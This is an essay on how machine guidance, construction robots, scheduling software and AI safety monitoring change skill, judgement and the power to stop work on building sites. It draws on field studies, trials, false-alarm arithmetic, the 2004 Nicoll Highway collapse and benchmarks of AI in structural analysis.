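In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former metalworker, argued that managers use machines to separate the planning of a job from the doing of it. A craftsman does both. Once the planning has moved to an office, the employer can pay less for the remaining work, and workers find it hard to dispute how long a job should take. One of his examples was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. A machinist used to read the drawing, choose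 the order and speed of the cuts, and make the part. With the new machines, a programmer in an office often made these choices, while the machinist loaded the metal and watched the machine run.

Braverman accepted that a machinist could have learned to write the programs, but he thought employers would seldom choose this because dividing the work was cheaper and gave them more control. His critics answered that automation often creates new skills, and that employers sometimes gain more by trusting workers than by directing every movement. In 1977 the economist Andrew Friedman called this looser approach "responsible autonomy". Both sides accept that employers have a choice, and they disagree mainly about what employers usually choose. Evidence from manufacturing suggests that the choice is real. Davidsson and Steen (2026), in *Skills for Digitalization*, interviewed people at four companies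 in Norway and Sweden and found that moving to digital production involved several key decisions by employers.

Fyhn and Søraa (2017), in *Craftsmanship in the Machine*, looked for both effects on a building site. In 2016 Fyhn followed a team of carpenters as they built five nine-storey blocks of student housing in Trondheim. Factory robots had made the wooden elements, and the carpenters assembled them on a production-line schedule. Twenty-three small teams moved up through the blocks one after another, each with a week to finish a floor.

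Norwegian builders told Fyhn and Søraa that they worried less about losing their jobs than about losing the ability to build a house from scratch. One young carpenter who worked with prefabricated parts called himself an assembly worker. Yet carpenters in Trondheim helped plan the job and kept improving it. After a few weeks they could cut plasterboard without a ruler, and they had the boards delivered in small stacks near the rooms that needed them. The researchers concluded that such work takes no fewer skills than traditional building but uses them differently.

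That may not be true of everyone in the team. A carpenter could become very good at keeping the line moving and still forget how to frame a roof, and nobody tested for this. The employer was also unusual in keeping permanent staff when many competitors relied on agency labour, and the researchers thought craft skill depended on such stable teams. Even here, the company set the pace at one floor a week, so when the carpenters found a faster method, it moved people from the team to other work.

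### Excavators and graders that follow a digital model

Traditionally, an excavator operator digs a trench by reading a plan, following stakes or paint marks that show where and how deep to dig, and stopping occasionally so someone can measure the bottom. Between measurements, the operator judges depth by eye and by the feel of the machine.

Machine guidance replaces survey stakes with a digital model of the finished ground. Satellite receivers and tilt sensors locate the edge of the excavator's bucket, and a screen in the cab shows its height above or below the design. In semi-automatic versions, the operator moves the outer arm while the system moves the main arm and the bucket to hold the correct level. Graders, which smooth the ground with a long blade, use the same method. Contractors have used machine guidance on earthworks since the late 1990s, according to World Highways. Most of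 it is geometry rather than AI, but it is still useful evidence because operators have followed models drawn by other people for a generation.

The system takes over judging depth and slope, but the operator still decides where to position the machine, how to fill the bucket, where to put the soil, and whether the side of the trench looks likely to collapse. These choices take a long time to learn. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) cites research in which operators generally needed five to ten years to become experts. Even experienced operators can differ in productivity by up to 300%, according to a Volvo study reported in Construction Briefing's *The tech a former Caterpillar exec claims can improve even the best*.

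Trimble, which sells guidance systems, had 16 operators in Ohio dig a trench 15 metres long, 1 metre wide and half a metre deep. Construction Equipment's *Trimble studies show machine tech results* reports that novices took about 25 minutes by the conventional method and 8 minutes 25 seconds with the semi-automatic system, which made them faster than experts using the conventional method (9 minutes 56 seconds). Across all skill levels, the average improvement was almost 43% with the screen alone and almost 52% with the semi-automatic controls. All the operators dug accurately enough with every method.

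Practice may explain part of the novices' gain. HeavyQuip Magazine's *Trimble Proves How Much Automatic Guidance Improves Operators Perform* (2021) lists conventional digging as the first trial, and if the others followed in order, the novices had dug two trenches before they tried the semi-automatic controls. Digging a short, straight trench also requires few of the choices that separate experts from beginners.

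A harder task in Denmark produced a different result. Two operators shaped a 25-metre-wide slope beside a new highway, first without the system and then with it.

| Operator | Time without | Time with | Points within 3 cm without | Points within 3 cm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 years mainly on excavators | 37 minutes | 22 minutes | 43% | 74% |
| Occasional operator | 43 minutes | 31 minutes | 38% | 75% |

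The system made the two equally accurate, but it widened the gap between their times from six minutes to nine. With only two people, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that guidance takes over the measuring while experience still matters for the rest of the work.

Trimble did not take the system away again in either trial, so the results don't show whether the novices developed a feel for the right depth by watching the screen or learned only to follow it. The colonoscopy and programming trials tested for this difference, and an excavator trial could do so in an afternoon.

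Guidance also removes the need for a second person to check the depth of a dig. *The Influence of Real-Time Feedback on Excavator Operator Actions in Footing Excavation* (2025) describes an experiment on a South Korean building site in which one operator dug eight square foundation pits, four by the conventional method and four with guidance. In the conventional method, he sounded his horn when he wanted a check, and a colleague measured the depth with a hand-held satellite receiver and painted corrections on the ground. With guidance, he read the depth from his screen. The four pits then took 44 minutes instead of 61, and he moved the excavator 10 times instead of 20.

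The colleague measured the ground independently of the operator, though he was an imperfect check. He was sometimes busy running a small compactor, and the operator moved on from one pit before anyone discovered that its depth was wrong. With guidance, the operator uses the same model to see where to dig and to check whether he has dug correctly.

Suppose an operator sets up the system by touching the bucket to a reference point whose recorded height is 100 millimetres too high. The system then overestimates the bucket's height by the same amount, and he digs the whole trench 100 millimetres too deep while the screen shows no error. A drain laid in the trench would have the right slope but miss the pipe it was meant to join. To catch the mistake, he has to notice that the trench looks deep beside the existing pipe and check the bucket against a different known point. He therefore needs some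 surveying knowledge, although the system has removed most of his daily reasons to use it.

*How is the Profession of Excavator Operator Changing?* describes new tasks for operators, such as loading the model, setting reference points and checking that the display matches the structure to be built. It forecasts a sharp rise in the qualifications they need, but finds that training often omits the new systems because neither the training centre nor the employer has them. Some of the planning also moves to surveyors. A practitioner's account, BIM Corner's *The Surveyor’s Evolution On Model-Based BIM Projects*, reports that digital models have expanded the surveyor's job to include preparing files for the machines and checking their geometry. The transfer of planning out of the cab fits the pattern Braverman described, though much of it has gone to another skilled person on the site.

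Some operators have also gained authority. In ECL Civils' *Digital Machine Control in Construction*, a British contractor's promotional page, the operator Richard Appleby says that he works with less supervision and has responsibility that demands "a skill you can’t fast-track". His site manager says that he used to monitor the operators' work but now relies on them, and that six weeks of training would not bring an agency worker up to their level. This is responsible autonomy in Friedman's sense. Although the employer is advertising its staff, these accounts conflict with the idea that anyone can now do the job.

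An autonomous excavator takes over more of the operator's work. ENR, an American engineering magazine, describes machines from Built Robotics that dig trenches on solar farms under AI control while a person watches from a trailer. The company reported 45% more output than a single operator achieves. The person watching can stop the machine but no longer feels it vibrate and tilt, as an operator in the seat would, and Bainbridge's warning about monitoring applies directly. Designers can restore some of the missing sensation. In *Enhancing excavation performance and situational awareness* (2025), 62 people operated an excavator remotely in a virtual environment, and small electrical pulses on the skin improved their digging and perception of hazards.

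### Robots that mark, drill and lay bricks

Robots on building sites mostly do one task each. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) mentions the bricklaying robot SAM, the lifting arm MULE and the four-legged inspection robot Spot as already in use, and reports that no humanoid robots were operating on sites.

| Task | What the robot does | What the worker still does | What the worker can do about an error |
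|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Marks the positions of walls on the floor from a digital drawing | Confirms that the drawing is current, sets the starting point, clears obstructions | Measure from a known line and mark again by hand |
| Drilling | Positions and drives the drill | Approves the holes and watches for hidden pipes and steel | Stop the drill, though the hole remains |
| Bricklaying | Picks up bricks, applies mortar and places them | Builds corners and openings, inspects the wall | Pull out the bricks before the mortar sets |

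Labour has changed most in layout. The software company BuildOps describes a drywall job on which two people would have needed 348 hours each, or 696 in total, to mark the walls. With a robot, one person did it in 44 hours. The labour bill fell from about $52,000 to $3,300, though the contractor also paid $17,200 to rent and use the robot.

Workers who mark out walls by hand spend hours looking at the floor, and may notice that a column stands 50 millimetres from its position on the drawing, or that a door would open into a pipe. A layout robot can accurately print a line through the same conflict. The worker who stays with it can still notice the problem, but has a fraction of the time and no longer has to work out each dimension. But tired people also mark walls in the wrong place. A contractor on a large Californian hospital estimated that a layout robot saved more than $200,000 in correcting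 such mistakes, according to Projul, which sells construction software.

The evidence on drilling is about effort. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a two-armed robot, first steering it by remote control and later letting it do part of the work itself. Their average workload rating fell from 61.7 to 32.9. Mental demand was the highest-rated part of the remaining workload, at 40. The study shows that automation makes a robot less tiring to run, but it didn't compare the robot with an ordinary drill, so we don't know which of those is less tiring to use.

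The bricklaying robot SAM lays the long straight runs and leaves the mason the corners, the window openings and the inspection, which take the most judgement. This is good for an experienced mason, but apprentices usually practise on straight runs before anyone trusts them with a corner, so the robot takes the work they learn on. Engineers have the same problem when AI handles nine routine girders and leaves them the awkward tenth.

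People will have to oversee these robots for some time. Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency* summarises a study of ten robots on real projects. Most of the robots cut rework by more than half, but human oversight remained necessary in 80% of cases. The people overseeing them need to be able to tell whether a wall is well built.

### Software that assigns crews and scores subcontractors

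A superintendent who assigns crews knows who works well together, who has just come back from an injury, and who could use practice on a difficult lift. Crew-assignment software works from records such as qualifications, location and past output, and selects the crew with the lowest expected time or cost. The superintendent still has to cope when someone doesn't turn up, and she now also has to keep the records accurate, because anything missing from them has no effect on which crew the software selects.

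Scores for subcontractors have the same weakness. Suppose a contractor gives 40% of the score to price, 40% to punctuality and 20% to quality. Firm A gets 70, 90 and 80, for a total of 80. Firm B gets 80, 60 and 90, for a total of 74, and loses the job. Its punctuality is 60 because it finished four jobs out of ten late, but on three of those four, another trade had handed over the site late. If those three were not counted as late, Firm B's punctuality would be 90 and its total 86, and it would have won.

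A project manager who was there would remember the reason for the delay, but the software has only a finishing date unless somebody recorded that reason. Whatever rights the law may add, Firm B can ask for a correction if it knows that the score exists, what went into it and whom to ask. If it knows none of this, it gets fewer jobs and so fewer chances to improve its record.

Software that assigns crews can also stop people from acquiring skill, even when each assignment looks sensible. A program that minimises time will keep sending the most experienced crew to the difficult lifts because they are the fastest. The other crews get no practice, and the gap between the crews' records grows. A good foreman sometimes sends the second-best crew so that they can learn, with an experienced worker to supervise.

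No published field study appears to have followed crews or subcontractors before and after such software took over. *Construction industry transformation, social classes and artificial intelligence*, a summary of research at the University of Technology Sydney, predicts that AI will subordinate human agency to "algorithmic governance". Its author, Christopher Brown, bases this prediction on existing literature and policies, interpreted using the ideas of Marx and other political economists. The analysis extends Braverman's argument but adds no observations of people at work.

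Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Factor in Construction 4.0*, surveyed 33 American construction professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience. 73% said they would verify a digital schedule that conflicted with human judgement. About two-thirds would verify a safety plan and a cost estimate, and about a third would accept the output. The researchers also report that accountability scored lowest of the four qualities they measured, at 2.86 out of 5, and infer that digital tools may weaken people's sense of responsibility. That inference is shaky because the questions were about early-career employees in general, and the paper describes its scoring in two incompatible ways, so a low score might even mean more accountability. The answers about verifying are clearer, though they describe what senior people say they would do with time to think.

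The Trondheim site offers better evidence of how crews work under a rigid plan, although people, not AI, drew it up. A team that finished late had to compensate the next one, yet teams almost always finished on time, partly because they bent the rules for each other. Electricians who were still working on the floor let the carpenters bring in plasterboard on a Friday, and in return could come back to fit the heaters after the painters had finished. Software that reissued the plan every evening and counted each departure from it as an override would discourage such bargains. A firm could instead let crews enter the swaps, and would then have a better record of how the job actually runs.

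### Sparing people's backs

Many workers have good reason to welcome the machines. When a bricklayer leaves the trade at 50 with a ruined back, the trade loses her thirty years of skill. A lifting arm that kept her working until 60 would preserve far more skill than it removed. *In the age of AI, should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?* (Alter, 2026) cites an older study that found 105 overexertion injuries with days off work per 10,000 full-time masonry workers, compared with 69 across construction. In the study that Construction Executive summarises, eight of the ten robots reduced the risk of injury. The toolmaker Milwaukee Tool, describing what appears to be the same research, reports that time spent on hazardous tasks fell by an average of 72%.

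ENR mentions a solar farm in Michigan with more than 180,000 panels, each weighing at least 32 kilograms. Installing them by hand means lifting some 5,700 tonnes. When the contractor Barton Malow first brought a MULE to a site, two workers rolled their eyes at it. By the end of the day, one had moved to other work because he wasn't needed, and the other said he never wanted to work without a MULE.

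Lifting arms and guidance could also open the trades to people whom heavy work has kept out, including older beginners and many women. The Ohio novices show how quickly a beginner can become useful, but there is little evidence that more of these people are entering the trades. *Construction Work Futures* (Pink, Lyall and Korsmeyer, 2024), a Monash University study based on interviews, observation and workshops in the Australian industry, found women increasingly taking up new roles, but in senior management, technology startups and administration rather than in the trades. None of these sources followed workers long enough to show that their careers had become longer.

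Employers can also use the saved effort to increase output. Barton Malow has begun asking for concrete blocks twice the usual length, which weigh 36 kilograms instead of 17. The old size was roughly what one person could comfortably lift. With the new blocks, masons can no longer simply continue by hand if the lifting arm breaks down, and those who distrust the machine have lost a practical way to refuse it. Robots can also injure workers by striking them. CDC's *Transforming Construction* describes computer models of such collisions, which researchers use to estimate how much force would be safe.

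A machine can relieve physical strain without taking decisions away from the worker. A MULE spares the mason's back by carrying the weight of the block, while she still decides where it goes. The trade-off is harder with excavators. Appleby says guidance makes his work safer because fewer people have to stand near the machine, but one of the people it removes is the colleague who used to check the depth.

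### Apprentices who can tell when the system is wrong

Lance Mazzariello is a union carpenter and a vice president of a construction firm in greater Boston that is adopting the new technology. *Construction must preserve trades knowledge to know when AI is wrong* (Mazzariello, 2026) starts with a younger worker studying a drawing on a tablet. The dimensions are correct and everything seems to fit, but an experienced colleague looks at the drawing, then at the wall, and says it won't work. Mazzariello says the experienced worker is usually right, and wants apprenticeships to teach technology alongside the trade so that the industry can modernise without losing workers like that.

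The colleague knows things that the drawing doesn't show. A cabinet 2.4 metres tall may fit in the tablet's drawing but jam on site if the old wall leans 20 millimetres over that height. A carpenter who has fitted cabinets in old buildings checks the wall with a level before trusting any drawing, whether a person or an AI produced it. Separate software training would teach an apprentice to read the tablet, but probably not to recognise when to stop relying on it. Mazzariello argues from experience rather than measurements, and his argument holds even if AI is rarely wrong, as long as the errors show up at the wall and someone there can recognise them.

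The Monash researchers found that direct experience of the industry had helped digital projects succeed, and they doubt that employers can simply retrain the workforce to suit machines designed elsewhere. They also expect troubleshooting to become a specialist job for people who understand both the technology and the building work. Many of the people they spoke to were not worried about losing their jobs, but the fieldwork predates the AI of 2026, so that may have changed.

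Others hope AI can store workers' knowledge. Construction Executive's *The AI Apprentice* (2026) expects more than 40% of American construction workers to retire by 2031 and proposes using AI to preserve what they know. It also notes that veterans can diagnose a machine by its sound but have never written down how. An AI system can learn this only if someone records the sound along with the diagnosis, and a new worker who looks up the answer still hasn't learned to recognize the fault by ear.

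An opinion article in Contractor suggests that apprentices bring a journeyman (a worker who has completed an apprenticeship) an AI-generated first attempt and a written list of what they think is wrong with it. The journeyman then spends less time on paperwork and more on explaining why a conclusion is mistaken. This resembles the fault-finding exercises for engineers, with the advantage that the faults are real. It works only if apprentices already know enough to find some of the faults, so they probably have to do each task themselves the first few times.

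Such practice would take excavator operators little time. An apprentice could dig the first trenches with the screen covered, estimate the depth of each, and then uncover the screen to compare. Trimble's novices took about 17 minutes longer to dig a trench without the system, so ten practice trenches would add less than three hours on the machine. Nobody has tested whether ten would be enough.

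## Who judges the danger when AI monitors structures and sites?

Besides judging depth, excavator operators have to decide whether the side of a trench will hold, and software now contributes to judgements of this kind. Cameras, ground sensors and wearable devices produce far more readings than a supervisor could study, so software selects the few that a person will see.

### From a reading to a decision

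Suppose a sensor in a retaining wall shows that the top of the wall has moved 18 millimetres towards the excavation. A model compares this with the movement engineers expect at that depth of digging. If the movement passes a threshold, say 25 millimetres, the system sends an alarm, and somebody decides whether to carry on, investigate or stop work.

AI mainly changes how a monitoring system interprets its readings. People still choose where to put the sensors, where to set the threshold, who receives the alarm and who may stop the job, and a bad choice on any of these can make an accurate model useless. An older camera system might raise an alarm whenever a worker comes within five metres of an excavator, and anyone on site can read and dispute that rule. The threshold may be harder to question in a model trained on example images, because the model may not contain a specific distance.

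| Monitoring | What the software uses | What a person receives | A danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and structures | Readings of movement, tilt and force | An alarm when a reading passes a limit | Movement between two sensors |
| Bridge inspection | Photographs, often from drones | Marked cracks and a proposed condition rating | Hollow concrete under a sound surface |
| Site cameras | Video of workers and machines | An alert about a missing helmet or a worker near a machine | A trench behind a parked lorry |
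| Wearables | Location, movement or heart rate | A vibration or a message | A cracked scaffold board |
| Predictive risk scores | Past incidents, schedules and weather | A ranking of crews or sites | A hazard that nobody has reported |

Camera systems mostly look for missing protective equipment, fall hazards, workers too close to machines and untidy work areas, according to *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025). Supervisors look for the same things, but Gbiengu (2026) notes that observation on site depends on managers' experience and can be biased, tedious and slow. A supervisor responsible for six trenches can also be at only one of them at a time.

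### Ten dangers and 209 alarms

Dangerous moments are rare, so even an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 observations in a week, and 10 of them show a real danger. It catches 95% of the dangers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe observations.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Safe | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
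| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 22 of the 209 alarms is real, so there is roughly a 40% chance that the first 20 will all be false. After 20 false alarms, the supervisor has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and she may start dismissing alarms without looking. If she checks a random half of them, she catches 47.5% of the dangers instead of 95%, even though the software is as accurate as before.

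The supervisor may not have time to check all 209 alarms, which would take more than ten hours a week at three minutes each. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* argues that firms should state, as a number, how much output their people can review and compare it with how much they have to review. A supervisor with two hours a week for alarms could check 40 of the 209.

When the system is quiet, people learn the opposite habit of trusting it. In the same example, a danger is present in only about one of every 19,600 observations that raise no alarm. Someone who stops looking around when there is no alarm will therefore be right for a very long time, and nothing will correct the habit. But these figures cover only what the system observed, so the 10,000 observations don't include a trench that the camera cannot see.

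The firm could raise the threshold. Suppose the system then catches 80% of the dangers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe observations. Alarms drop to 58 a week, and 14% of them are real, but the system misses two dangers a week instead of one every two weeks. Whoever sets the threshold accepts those extra misses on the workers' behalf, and that person may be a vendor's engineer who has never visited the site.

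The PYMNTS trade article *Construction Embraces AI Agents, Safety Systems and Robotics as Labor Pressures Mount* warns that badly designed safety systems can overwhelm supervisors with alerts and leave people unsure who is accountable. It gives no measurements of how supervisors respond.

### When a camera flags a safe worker

Some AI models have a false alarm rate far above 2%. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested whether two vision-language models, AI systems that answer questions about images, could tell if an excavator was about to hit a worker. Transport and contact incidents, which include blows from vehicles and machines, accounted for 39% of the 1,034 deaths of American construction workers on the job in 2024.

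Zhou prepared 355 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same worker in the same scene, close to an excavator in one image and well clear of it in the other. Of the two models tested, one wrongly called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and the other called all of them hazardous.

Zhou could recover the distance between the worker and the excavator from the models' internal values, and the models usually gave a closer worker a higher hazard score. But having both in the same picture raised the score so much that distance rarely changed the answer. When Zhou removed the worker, the first model labeled only 11% of the scenes hazardous. On a real site, a worker and an excavator may be in view together for most of the day.

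A sharper camera would not fix this, because the models had already extracted the information they needed. Zhou got better results by making the first model's answer depend on its own information about distance. The model then correctly cleared 58% of safe scenes, compared with 36% when only the threshold was adjusted to catch the same share of hazards. It still raised false alarms in 42% of safe scenes.

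Both models were small and freely available, and stronger models existed by late 2026, so the rates may not apply to commercial products. A contractor could still use the method by photographing a worker at various distances from a parked excavator and checking whether the system's answer changes.

### Monitoring the worker as well as the hazard

A wearable device can warn the person in danger directly. If a tag on a worker's vest vibrates when a reversing excavator approaches, the worker can step away without waiting for a supervisor. This gives the worker more agency, at least while the alarms are mostly accurate. The same tag may also record where the worker has been all day.

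Sriram, Mokaria and Singh (2026), in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification*, describe a system that uses body-worn and fixed cameras to produce a safety report on each worker at the end of the shift. The report gives the time and an image of every apparent violation, the federal safety standard that applies, and a score for the strain in the worker's posture. This timing avoids interrupting anyone and gives a manager time to review the report properly, but it is too late to prevent an accident that day.

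AI monitoring also directs attention to the individual worker. Suppose a roofer works with her harness unclipped because nobody has installed an anchor. The camera image shows her breaking a rule, but a foreman on the roof would see that the anchor is missing. That is the contractor's failure, and it endangers the next roofer too.

Devices that estimate fatigue or stress also pose a problem in Europe, where the law allows AI to infer workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons.

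Predictive risk scores are even harder for people on site to judge, because there is no image or reading to check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an average crew has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious injury on any shift, and software rates one crew's risk at four times that. That crew would still finish about 9,996 of every 10,000 shifts without a serious injury, so its foreman cannot learn from experience whether the score is right. If one crew honestly reports every near miss and another reports none, a program that learns from incident records could also rank the honest crew as more dangerous.

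### Photographs that no inspector sees

Frequent false alarms do less harm in bridge inspection, because an inspector can check a flagged photograph without interrupting a crew. Suppose the 10,000 observations are drone photographs of a bridge, 10 of which show a serious crack. At 20 seconds each, an inspector would need about 56 hours to look at them all. With the software, she looks only at the 209 flagged photographs, most of which show no serious crack, and finishes in 70 minutes.

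The larger risk is in the photographs that the software did not flag. Nobody looks at them, and on average they contain one serious crack for every two inspections like this one. Checking 500 of them would give the inspector only about a 2.5% chance of finding one. She is more likely to catch the software's mistakes by examining the bridge another way, such as by tapping the concrete at the bearings. American rules still require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection, but she could spend that time examining the structure or looking at a screen.

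An error in a rating can also spread. Suppose the software proposes a 6 for a deck that should be rated 4, and a second program uses that rating to plan repairs. The engineer who reads the plan sees a repair date several years away and has no reason to check the photographs. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* warns that each program may have a competent owner while nobody is in a position to notice an error passing from one program to the next.

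### Do injuries fall, and do people keep looking?

Some firms report large improvements in safety. In *ConstructAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a system that more than a dozen large Chinese projects have used since early 2024. It analyses video from helmet cameras, fixed cameras and drones, and sends corrections to workers' phones. In one phase it recorded 929 violations by 168 workers. The developers report that minor injuries fell by 36% and repeat violations by 45%, and that the share of violations corrected rose from 2.3% to 75.8%.

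These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Injuries can fall because a project has moved from steelwork to painting, so the 36% drop should be compared with the change at similar sites that lacked the system. The developers also say that the average response time fell from six hours to under ten seconds, which is enough time to send a message to a phone but rarely enough to fix a scaffold.

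The US contractor Suffolk uses cameras from Arrowsight. The trade show CONEXPO-CON/AGG reports that a multi-year pilot cut the frequency of workers' compensation claims by more than 50%. But people review the footage every day, and off-site engineers choose short clips for coaching. The result supports using cameras with human review and coaching, but doesn't show what automatic detection would achieve alone. Claims are also an imperfect measure of injuries, because they fall if injured workers decide not to file.

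It is less clear whether people on monitored sites still look for hazards themselves. ConstructAI sends workers instructional videos as well as corrections, so it could teach them to recognise hazards. Fewer repeat violations would suggest that it does, but workers may have learned only what the camera flags. A test would have to include hazards that the system does not detect.

Farooqui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that construction professionals may take a lack of alerts as a sign of safety. In their own small survey, the statement that over-trust in automated alerts affects attention scored 3.42 out of 5, just above neutral.

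### The Nicoll Highway collapse, 2004

On the day an excavation collapsed at Nicoll Highway in Singapore, a site engineer felt reassured because the monitoring system had raised no alarms. The project used ordinary analysis software, sensors and fixed limits, not AI.

A joint venture of the builders Nishimatsu and Lum Chang was digging a railway tunnel for Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) through deep soft clay beside a six-lane highway. Two concrete walls held back the clay, and steel struts between the walls kept them from moving inwards. Each strut pressed on a waler, a steel beam that runs along the wall and spreads the force. At about 3.30 p.m. on 20 April 2004, when the pit was some 30 metres deep, the walls caved in and killed four people. Part of the highway sank by as much as 13 metres.

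The Singapore government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) blames the collapse on two main design errors, which left both the wall and the connections between the struts and the walers too weak. The weak connections, together with deviations during construction, left the system of struts and walers about 50% weaker than it should have been.

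*Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) traces the weak wall to a choice the designers made in the analysis software. They could have entered the strength of the clay directly, but they followed the software manual's recommendation and let the program calculate it from other soil properties. For this clay, the result was about 18% too high. This made the calculated force on the wall only about 4% too low at any one stage of digging, but the error built up as the pit got deeper, and the calculated wall movement was about half of what the direct method gave.

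About three months before the collapse, a university professor pointed out the mistake at two other places on the project. LTA's senior technical staff also stressed how serious it was, but the designers defended their method and senior managers took no action.

The instruments then recorded more wall movement than the analysis had predicted. The movement passed its alarm limit, and the project team relaxed the limit twice. Each time, they justified the change with a back analysis, which means adjusting the soil properties in a model until its results match the measurements. They assumed weaker soil, and the model then produced the recorded movement.

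But the model matched only the largest movement, not the curve of the wall. About three weeks before the collapse, the wall had bent so sharply that it was yielding. Weaker soil should also have pushed harder on the struts, yet the measured forces in them were falling. The committee warned that a back analysis can degenerate into "a curve fitting exercise for the purpose of justifying the continuation of work". All the experts at the inquiry agreed that the second back analysis gave grounds for stopping work in that area.

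The strut alarms never went off because their limits covered only overload, starting at 50% of a strut's maximum design force. Too little force is also dangerous, because the wall then lacks support the designers counted on. The design required the builder to jack each strut to 75% of the maximum, but within an hour a strut at the ninth level had fallen to 15%. Just before the collapse, it had still not passed 35%, and the nine levels of struts together were supplying 67% of the design force.

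Those percentages may not be exact. The Committee of Inquiry's interim report, *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), found that the builder and LTA had relied extensively on strut readings that turned out to be wrong. Endicott adds that nobody had properly corrected the data from faulty gauges. So the team trusted poor readings and also missed the warning in them.

At about 8 a.m. on the day of the collapse, staff saw walers buckling. The site engineer checked the computer monitoring and found that the strut forces were below their alarm levels. Workers tried to strengthen the walers with concrete. For six hours, people heard the steel making a "thung" sound. The order to evacuate came only in mid-afternoon.

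### Who could have stopped the work

Nobody issued a stop-work order until after the collapse, when the Chief Inspector of Factories ordered one while rescuers were searching for the dead. The committee held the whole LTA project team responsible for failing to stop work, and put the main responsibility on the most senior LTA officer with overall control of the contract.

The way LTA organised the project made it harder to stop work. LTA was the developer, supervised the work and contained the unit responsible for building control. According to the interim report, the complicated relationships between the parties led to conflicts over who should resolve problems and left a gap in decision-making. The team also had a deadline, and Endicott writes that it was trying to complete two months' work in one month so that it could hand over the site.

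As the two walls moved towards each other, the force in the struts between them should have risen, and a program that compared the two measurements could have flagged the mismatch weeks earlier. But a professor had already warned about the analysis, and by the last morning the steel was visibly buckling. An AI alarm would have gone to the same managers, working to the same deadline, and they could have relaxed its limit too.

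Monitoring may strengthen or weaken a worker's power to stop a job. Suppose a foreman sees water seeping into a trench and takes six people out for 40 minutes while he waits for an engineer. Video of the water would support him if a manager complained about the delay. But a manager who received only an activity report would see that six people had stopped working and not see why.

The same camera can monitor both safety and productivity. Rogerson (2026), in *Sitemetric AI camera monitors construction sites*, describes a camera system that checks for hard hats and vests, flags workers without a company badge, and gives contractors information on workforce activity. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) warns that workers may resist or disengage if they think AI is mainly there to monitor them. It reports stronger adoption where firms explain that the aim is to prevent injuries, not measure productivity,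 and where they involve supervisors and workers' representatives. Workers will find that explanation easier to believe if managers cannot get productivity figures from the safety cameras.

However, whether workers accept a camera does not show whether they feel able to stop a job. Injury and compliance figures do not measure this either. A firm would need to record who stopped work, why, and what happened to them afterwards, because a fall in stoppages could mean that the site had become safer or that workers had become more afraid to stop work.

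After the collapse, LTA arranged to appoint specialist monitoring contractors itself instead of leaving this to the builder. It also required site staff to immediately report any reading above its trigger value to a committee that included senior staff. This makes it harder for a project team to relax a limit on its own. The committee of inquiry wanted stopping work to be "an exercisable and realistic option". It recommended that senior managers have enough experience to make that decision, and that workers have the power to report unsafe practices and remove hazards themselves.

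## Does the loss of skill matter if AI does the work better?

The power to stop a job or reject a design makes a structure safer only if the person who uses it is usually right. If software judged girders and trenches better than any engineer or foreman, people who overruled it would mostly make things worse. It would then be hard to justify the cost of maintaining their skills.

### The case for letting skills go

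Professions drop skills whenever a tool makes them unnecessary. Few engineers today could do a long calculation with logarithm tables, and no client would pay them to. By this reasoning, sizing bridge girders by hand is valuable only because it produces safe girders. Once a machine sizes them more reliably, an engineer who keeps up the skill is using time she could spend on drainage or cost, and the people who drive over the bridge gain nothing from it.

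Experts also make more mistakes than they notice. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists, they found that the AI was right and the physicists' own solutions contained subtle errors. In those cases, a reviewer who changed the AI's answers to match her own would have added mistakes.

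This evidence comes from physics, and every problem had a clear question and an answer someone could check. Chandra and colleagues point out that people still have to choose the question and turn it into a calculation. For a bridge, that means judging what the ground is like and deciding what the structure must carry.

### How well AI handles structural problems

Early tests made AI look unfit for structural work. GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of one set of statics questions from an American engineering licensing exam. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 for the support forces on simple beams, 500 times for each arrangement of loads, in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*. In some cases where the beam overhung its support, the model was right less than 10% of the time. When it wrote code for an analysis program and ran it, its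 accuracy rose above 99%.

Newer models often don't need that help. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 problems on flat trusses. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 97.0%, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. The models also marked worked solutions with a planted mistake, and they found the wrong step in 90.4% to 100% of cases. A firm could therefore use a second AI instead of a human reviewer, though these mistakes were easy to find. Each neatly typed solution contained one mistake, of one of two types, nearly always in the first or second step.

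A complete job is harder for AI than a textbook problem. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that start with a client's request and require a computer model, an analysis and a report. An attempt succeeded only if every required part was right. On 50 well-specified tasks, the agents succeeded 22.0% of the time with general guidance and 82.9% with specialised engineering guidance and checks. The best model reached 97.3%. With general guidance, 87.0% of attempts produced a structural model, but only 25.0% produced one that matched the reference. When the agents had to work from images or drawing files, they succeeded 53.2% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what AI could do by the end of 2026.

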